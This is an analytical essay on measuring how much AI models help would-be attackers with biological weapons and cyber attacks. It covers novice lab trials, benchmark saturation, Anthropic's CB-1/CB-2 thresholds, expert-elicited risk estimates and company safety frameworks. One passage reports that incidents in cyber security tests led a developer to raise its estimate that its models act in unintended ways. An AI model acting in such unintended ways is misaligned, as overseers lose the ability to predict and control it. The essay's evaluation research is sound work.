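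Anthropic has tested people with more training, but only on planning. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned difficult biological work. Those with AI models did significantly better than those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. There seems to be no public trial of how much AI helps trained scientists in the laboratory. That is a serious gap, because a scientist who can already do the practical work may be able to act on good advice that would be useless to a novice.

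### Why did the models help more on paper?

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to learn from written instructions. Examples include keeping samples sterile and seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. If lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle, a model could help a great deal with written tasks but very little with laboratory work. The participants' opinions fit this explanation, since both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show what is hard to describe in text.

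Tacit knowledge may be a large part of why so few people in either group finished, but it doesn't explain which tasks the models helped with most. They helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends heavily on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. They seem to have helped least with finishing the DNA task, where much of the difficulty was in analysing sequences and choosing the right pieces and materials, which can be done on paper.

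Wrong advice is a better explanation. In the transcripts of the DNA task, Hong and colleagues found that models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the others but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An expert would probably have noticed some of the mistakes, but a novice had little to check them against.

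The computer study shows that checking a model's answers is hard even for people who try. Zhang and colleagues report that about 83 per cent of those with models tried to verify the answers. But when people with models said they were completely confident, they scored only about 45 per cent on average. A mistake like this loses a point in a written test, but in a laboratory it can waste days. Afterwards, the novice may not know whether the advice was wrong or he carried it out badly.

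Bad advice can hinder people even when they can see that it's wrong. While designing the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often told volunteers to press a red button that wasn't on the equipment. The volunteers could see the mistake but didn't know what to do instead. The o1 model used in the final version seemed not to have this problem, though users complained that they had to sift through its long answers.

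Poor use of the models clearly mattered in the computer study, since people often scored well below the models they were using. The evidence is weaker for the laboratory study. Some people hardly used the models, and 40 per cent of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed sample might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is a poor test, because people who are stuck probably ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking. A better test would give much longer training to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

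Low statistical power doesn't easily explain the gap between the two trials, though it can explain why a modest benefit in the laboratory failed to reach significance. The odds ratio for the core sequence was about 0.78 in the laboratory and 4.16 in the computer study. If the true ratios were equal, sampling error would produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time. The calculation is rough because it rests on nine successes in the laboratory, but it suggests that the models really did help less there, at least with finishing the whole sequence.

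It is also possible that the people who finished needed the least help. Participants had to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus task, so if success at the virus and DNA tasks were unrelated, about 2 per cent of the internet group would have finished the sequence (0.12 × 0.18). In fact 6.6 per cent did, so the same people tended to succeed at both. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at growing cells. If a few very able novices can finish without a model, and most others can't finish even with one, a model can help many people get further without changing how many finish.

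### Which way could a trial err?

Conditions in a trial differ from those of a real attempt, and some of the differences raise the success rate while others lower it. The effect on uplift can be different again, because uplift depends on the gap between the two groups. The table gives the likely effects for the laboratory trial:

| Feature of the trial | Effect on success | Effect on measured uplift |
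|---|---|---|
| Free equipment, materials and premises | Raises it | Unclear, as it leaves out any help with obtaining them |
| Work divided into separate, simplified tasks | Raises it | Unclear |
| No advice from other people | Lowers it | Raises it if a model can replace such advice |
| Only 156 hours, and no study at home | Lowers it | Lowers it if people need longer to learn to use a model well |
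| Participants less determined than an attacker | Lowers it | Unclear |
| Safety filters switched off | Raises it with models | Raises it compared with the public versions |

The free equipment probably affected the success rate most. A real attacker would have to find premises, buy materials and avoid attention, and the trial tested none of this. The participants also didn't have to use the product of one task in the next, so a flaw in their DNA couldn't ruin their virus. The 5 to 7 per cent who finished the core sequence therefore showed that they could do the main parts of the work, but not that they could do the whole project alone.

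Time and motivation probably have the opposite effect. The participants received hourly pay and a bonus at the end, which is enough to keep most people attending but may not make them persist after repeated failures. Someone with a strong motive could keep trying for a year and study in the evenings. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered using payment to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it could attract people who care mainly about the money.

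The choice of task is another source of error. Researchers can't ethically ask people to do the dangerous work, so they use a safe task instead, and a model may be more helpful with one than with the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well results on the safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. As an example of a passing standard, they propose that the prediction account for more than 25 per cent of the variation. That is a low standard, because up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and the dangerous task may be less similar to the safe task than the tasks used in the check.

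The models tested also become outdated quickly. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the laboratory trial, and later systems may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Users and software improve too. A novice who has used AI models daily for years may ask better questions than one who has had four hours of training.

### Trials twice a year

Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR that researchers should run large trials about every six months and use the results to check what benchmark scores mean. Between trials, developers would keep testing each new model with benchmarks. They can't run a trial before each release, because a rigorous one takes many weeks and they often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was under way.

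The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The comparison slightly favors trials, because testers can rerun a benchmark on every new model but have to repeat a trial with new people. Righetti replies that models now beat experts on most new benchmarks within months, so a benchmark doesn't stay useful for long either.

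In his view, staff are the scarcer resource. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, designing and testing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. He expects later trials to be quicker to prepare, and says it is easy to let the same participants use another model. But researchers would need a separate group for each model to find out which one helped, and the groups in this trial were already too small.

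Righetti also limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model is more helpful than expected, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model. He adds that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the help people would get in real life, so he wants them to be one source of evidence among several.

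To connect trials with benchmarks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation to past results:

predicted uplift = *b*₁ × score on benchmark 1 + *b*₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

The weights *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on would come from models that have been through both kinds of test. A developer could then put a new model's benchmark scores into the equation and run a trial only as a spot check, or if the predicted uplift was too high. But two trials a year would give only ten results after five years, which is very few for estimating several weights. Desai and colleagues also found that capability benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order, so it would be hard to tell which of them should get the weight. The data might support only a single weighted average.

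Romero-Severson and colleagues propose first running one or more large trials to see where a model helps a novice and where it fails, and then building a benchmark from those cases. The items could include video and sound as well as text. For example, a model might be shown a laboratory machine and asked how to start it, and it would lose the point if it mentioned a red button that the machine doesn't have.

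## How do scores enter decisions about dangerous models?

Developers rarely have time to run a trial with people before they release a model, so most decisions rest on benchmark scores and the judgment of a few experts. Companies usually turn the scores into a decision by setting a capability threshold and adding safeguards once they can no longer show that a model is below it. They can also use the scores to estimate how much harm people would do with the model, but these estimates are still experimental.

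### Why a fail is better evidence than a pass

Suppose a company tests for one dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through failed experiments. In this example, a model is dangerous if it has the ability and harmless if it doesn't. A model passes if it scores above a certain line, so a pass suggests that it is dangerous. Before the test, the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Dangerous models pass 95 per cent of the time, and harmless ones pass 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because they know the facts but explain them badly. These numbers are invented.

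Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous if it passes:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(dangerous) × P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass)

Both dangerous and harmless models can pass, so P(pass) is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185. The probability that a model is dangerous if it passes is 0.095/0.185, or about 51 per cent, so a pass leaves the question open. If it fails, the probability is 0.005/0.815, or about 0.6 per cent, which nearly rules the danger out.

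Saturation and poor elicitation both make the test less useful:

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 95% | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Nearly saturated test | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |
| Hard test, poor elicitation | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |

If harmless models pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 10.5 per cent, so it provides very little evidence. Poor elicitation mainly makes a fail less informative. If testers bring out the ability in only half of the dangerous models, a fail leaves a 6 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, ten times the chance with better elicitation.

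The starting estimate matters too. If the new model is far stronger than its predecessors, the company might reasonably start from 50 per cent instead of 10. Then, even if the model failed the hard test, the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

Adding more tests helps less than one might hope, because capability benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order, as Desai and colleagues found. A harmless model that passes one test will therefore often pass the next. If the second test were independent of the first and equally good, passing it would raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 51 to 91 per cent.

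Suppose the company has decided to release a model without extra safeguards only if the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. A fail on the hard test, with good elicitation, meets that threshold. No result on the nearly saturated test does, because even a fail leaves a 5 per cent chance of danger. If the company has only that test, it has to add the safeguards, find a better test or accept more risk than it said it would.

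### Eight developers in June 2025

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about biological tests of their models. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran such tests. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

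Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, and models had largely saturated the first two. Ho and Berg considered the virology test by far the most informative, because it targets practical know-how. In one part of LAB-Bench, a model has to find errors that the question-writers added to published protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what threat a high score on this part would indicate.

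They concluded, consistent with the calculation above, that a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. They gave more weight to models outperforming expert virologists, but were still reluctant to infer from a model's answers to written questions that it would help a real person.

The other tests were also hard to interpret, but because the developers disclosed so little about them. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic published a threshold of five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent. Either the scale went above 100 per cent or nobody could have reached the threshold, and readers could not tell which because Anthropic had not published the scale. Publishing the maximum score seems unlikely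 to help an attacker.

Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that chatbots add much biological risk. One is that laboratory work needs physical skill, which written tests don't measure. The other is that it needs equipment and premises, which are expensive and hard to get unnoticed. They thought both objections had some merit but didn't rule out the danger. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions. Those two views are compatible because the tests were too weak to settle the question.

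The laboratory trial with 153 novices has since tested physical skill directly, but it was too small to settle that objection, and it didn't test the one about premises. Anthropic no longer tries to show that its leading models are below the threshold that Ho and Berg discussed. It assumes that they are above it, and the arguments are now about a higher threshold.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5

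In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers trials with people, red-teaming by experts, long written tasks in virology and several sets of questions, including LAB-Bench. Anthropic described the stricter safeguards as precautionary and provisional, and did not claim that any of these tests proved the model dangerous. It gave the continued improvement in the model's knowledge and abilities as its reason, and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg).

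In the terms of the invented example, Anthropic had no remaining results that could bring the chance of danger below its limit. Adding the safeguards was sensible, provided the harm they might prevent was much larger than the burden they placed on ordinary users.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular reports. *Section 2* also reports that Mythos Preview had saturated many of the concrete tests, so the assessment depended partly on judgment.

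Anthropic still uses thresholds, and now has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons.

The wording of CB-2 has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks company policies, reports that the earlier text was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The later text requires that a model be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification rather than a substantive change.

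The change in wording could still affect the outcome. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for that model and Claude Mythos 5, puts Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader of the older wording might well have thought that such a model had crossed the threshold. Under the newer wording, a model can greatly help a team of experts and stay below the threshold because it can't replace them.

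Anthropic also seems to have applied a different standard of proof. It treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold because there was doubt, but concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 despite acknowledging considerable doubt. That may be defensible if the safeguards for CB-2 are much more burdensome, but it makes "below the threshold" a weaker assurance than it was.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) likewise treated Claude Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, but gave it broader safeguards than the earlier Claude Opus 5. These safeguards also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. A model can therefore get stricter safeguards without crossing the next threshold.

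#### What a judgment about CB-2 rests on

An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2. But it finds that most of the case for this depends on experts who tried to get useful help from the model and judged its strategy, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

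This is rule-out evidence, so its strength depends on how likely the experts were to find the ability if it was there. Suppose each expert has a 20 per cent chance of finding it in the time available. The chance that all of them miss it, if they work independently, is 51 per cent for three experts (0.8³) and 11 per cent for ten.

The review raises a similar worry about an automated design task. Anthropic gave the model a million tokens, worth about $50 at the price of the related Claude Fable 5.1, and two hours of computing. People doing the same task had two to three hours, and the review puts a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. Cost is a crude way to compare effort, but Anthropic could easily raise the model's budget until the score stops improving, and publish the curve of score against budget.

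The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no outside check of its chemical and biological assessment, although it had let third parties examine the model for some other risks. Ho and Berg had pointed out in 2025 that a developer has an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates work and delay. Outside testers have less reason to do so. Because so much depends on the opinions of a few people, a second group of experts would probably add more than another benchmark.

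### Judging a model by comparison

Developers can skip much of this work if a new model is weaker than one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

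Anthropic applied this argument to weapons for the two models that followed Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1, so Anthropic treats it as past that threshold. Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and since Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was too. Anthropic tested the small Claude Haiku 5.5 with four automated tests and no human experts or participants, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier.

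This is a reasonable use of benchmarks because the argument depends only on how models rank, and benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring danger.

However, a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the specific skill that matters. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, and a developer that looked only at an overall index would have missed this. Anthropic checked the result and found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use the advantage and also had trouble with long, open-ended research tasks.

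Rankings can also be vaguer than they sound. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 puts its ability to help develop new weapons at or below that of Opus 5. But the summary for Haiku 5.5 puts that model "below" Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. This inconsistency matters little because Anthropic places all of these models below CB-2, but it would matter if one of them were close to that threshold. Every comparison also depends on the original assessment, so if Anthropic was wrong about Opus 5.5, it may be wrong about the others as well.

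A developer may revise a risk assessment because of what its models have done rather than how they scored on a test. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its greater uncertainty to incidents during cyber security tests. These incidents provided evidence about the models' propensities that no capability score could have supplied.

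### Asking experts to turn scores into probabilities

A threshold applies to a model's ability, so it can't show how much harm a safeguard would prevent. Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To set a limit like that for an AI model, somebody has to convert the model's scores into probabilities of harm.

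In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from computer-security competitions. Each puzzle comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which gives a scale of difficulty.

The experts imagined a criminal group that tricks employees of a large company into giving it access, installs malicious software, and then steals data or demands a ransom. They estimated the chance of success at only one step, creating and installing the software. They assumed the group had already got past the earlier steps and could use the AI model without refusals. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25 per cent.

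The experts looked at five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours to solve. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. They then had five minutes to discuss their estimates in groups before revising them.

| AI model available to the criminals | Estimated chance of success at this step |
|---|---|
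| None | 25% |
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| A model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% |

If nothing else changed, the chance that the whole attack succeeds would rise in proportion to the chance of success at this step. Models from early 2025 would multiply it by 1.2 to 1.4, and a model that saturates Cybench would multiply it by 1.6 to 2.6. These estimates cover one step of one kind of attack and don't give the chance that an attack on a company succeeds.

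The panel was also tiny. Seven experts completed the exercise, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five were split by group. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 60, 55 and 60 per cent, while the two in the other both gave 33 per cent. The average is 48 per cent, an estimate that none of the five gave.

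After discussion, the groups held different views of what the puzzles measure. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real attacks consist of many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues took this to mean that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and that researchers should directly measure how much a model helps criminals, for instance in an experiment with and without AI.

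Better scores would probably not have resolved the experts' disagreement about real criminals, since they all had the same information about the puzzles. The procedure may also have pushed their estimates up. They all saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

### Six steps and nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a general method based on this idea. It has six steps:

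1. Choose the scenarios. In their cyber example, the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack came to 560, far too many to study one by one.
2. Break each scenario into the same four factors as in the burglary example, with a chance of success for each step.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, from incident reports and past cases.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, which in practice are benchmarks.
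5. Have experts estimate how each factor would change with AI, as in the Cybench study.
6. Combine the experts' ranges by simulation, as Righetti does.

The researchers tested one part of the method by planting errors. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention, but he was only one person, and noticing an implausible number is easier than producing a correct one.

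*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, with BountyBench as a second benchmark. The best AI models of October 2025 increased the estimated damage for seven of the nine. A model that could solve every task on both benchmarks would increase it much further.

Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates for this one scenario, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five experts with different backgrounds.

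The researchers compared the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware with those of the human experts. The probabilities agreed well, differing by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the estimated increases in total damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth.

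The simulated experts also produced a strange result. In two scenarios, attackers with the best AI models did less damage than attackers without AI. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts thought the tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of it was an accident of the statistics. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

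In an invented example, the number of attacks per year without AI has a lowest value of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 195, which gives an average of 40. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a narrow range of 8 to 16. The average falls by 70 per cent, to 12, even though the expert's estimate was that each such attacker had become slightly more active.

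Human experts also made odd estimates. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the benchmark task was. With nine experts, one such mistake can noticeably change the average.

The researchers say that the exact numbers should not guide decisions yet. They offer them so that critics can see where they disagree. For example, somebody who thinks that AI won't attract new criminals can change that one number and see what happens to the total. This is an advantage over a threshold that relies on a phrase like "significantly help", which doesn't allow such a recalculation.

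Saturation also limits this method. Murray and colleagues recommend benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench. Once models solve all of it, every later model will get the same estimate, however much better it is. Models have improved quickly at attacking simulated networks, so the top of that scale may already be of little use.

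So far, nobody seems to have checked the estimates against events. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly records show no increase, somebody should find out why. But the records are incomplete, because victims often hide attacks and criminals don't report failed ones. The researchers also left out improvements in defence, so flat damage might mean that AI helped attackers less than predicted, or that defenders kept up. It would be better to start by testing a narrower prediction, such as how often people complete one step of an attack in an experiment. Righetti's model of biological risk already starts from such trial results rather than from benchmark scores.

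| | Capability threshold | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the experts | Could this model give significant help? | How much would success rates and the number of attacks change? |
| Effect of a saturated benchmark | A pass is no longer news | The estimate stops rising |
| Size of the panels described here | Possibly fewer than ten | Five to nine, or simulated |
| What would show it was wrong | Usually unclear | Records of attacks, in principle |

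### What companies commit themselves to

Companies set out their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

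The criteria pair each threshold with a standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches it. For instance, a company might promise that once a model matches experts at troubleshooting, its filters will block 99 per cent of harmful requests in tests. To justify such a pair, the company must first say how much risk it will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining this, and none published the probability or severity of the harms it had identified. Without that information, an outsider can check whether a model has reached a threshold but can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place.

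Companies can also change or remove a threshold before they have to act on it. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, from August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold on cyber tests.

These percentages rate a company's written commitments, not how safe it is. A company with good practices would score badly if its document were vague, and detailed promises would earn a high score even if the company broke them. The scores also reflect a particular view of good practice. They come from SaferAI, which developed the risk estimates for cyber attacks, and several criteria reward companies for risk modelling. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The review covers Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite.

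The frameworks matter more now that laws refer to them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements.

The Code treats model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation as separate tasks. In the Cybench study, evaluation means finding out which puzzles a model can solve. Risk modelling means setting out how criminals get from a deceptive email to a ransom. Risk estimation means judging that the model raises their chance of success at one step from 25 to 35 per cent, and working out how much this adds to the yearly damage. A company that reports only benchmark scores, however many, has done only the evaluation.
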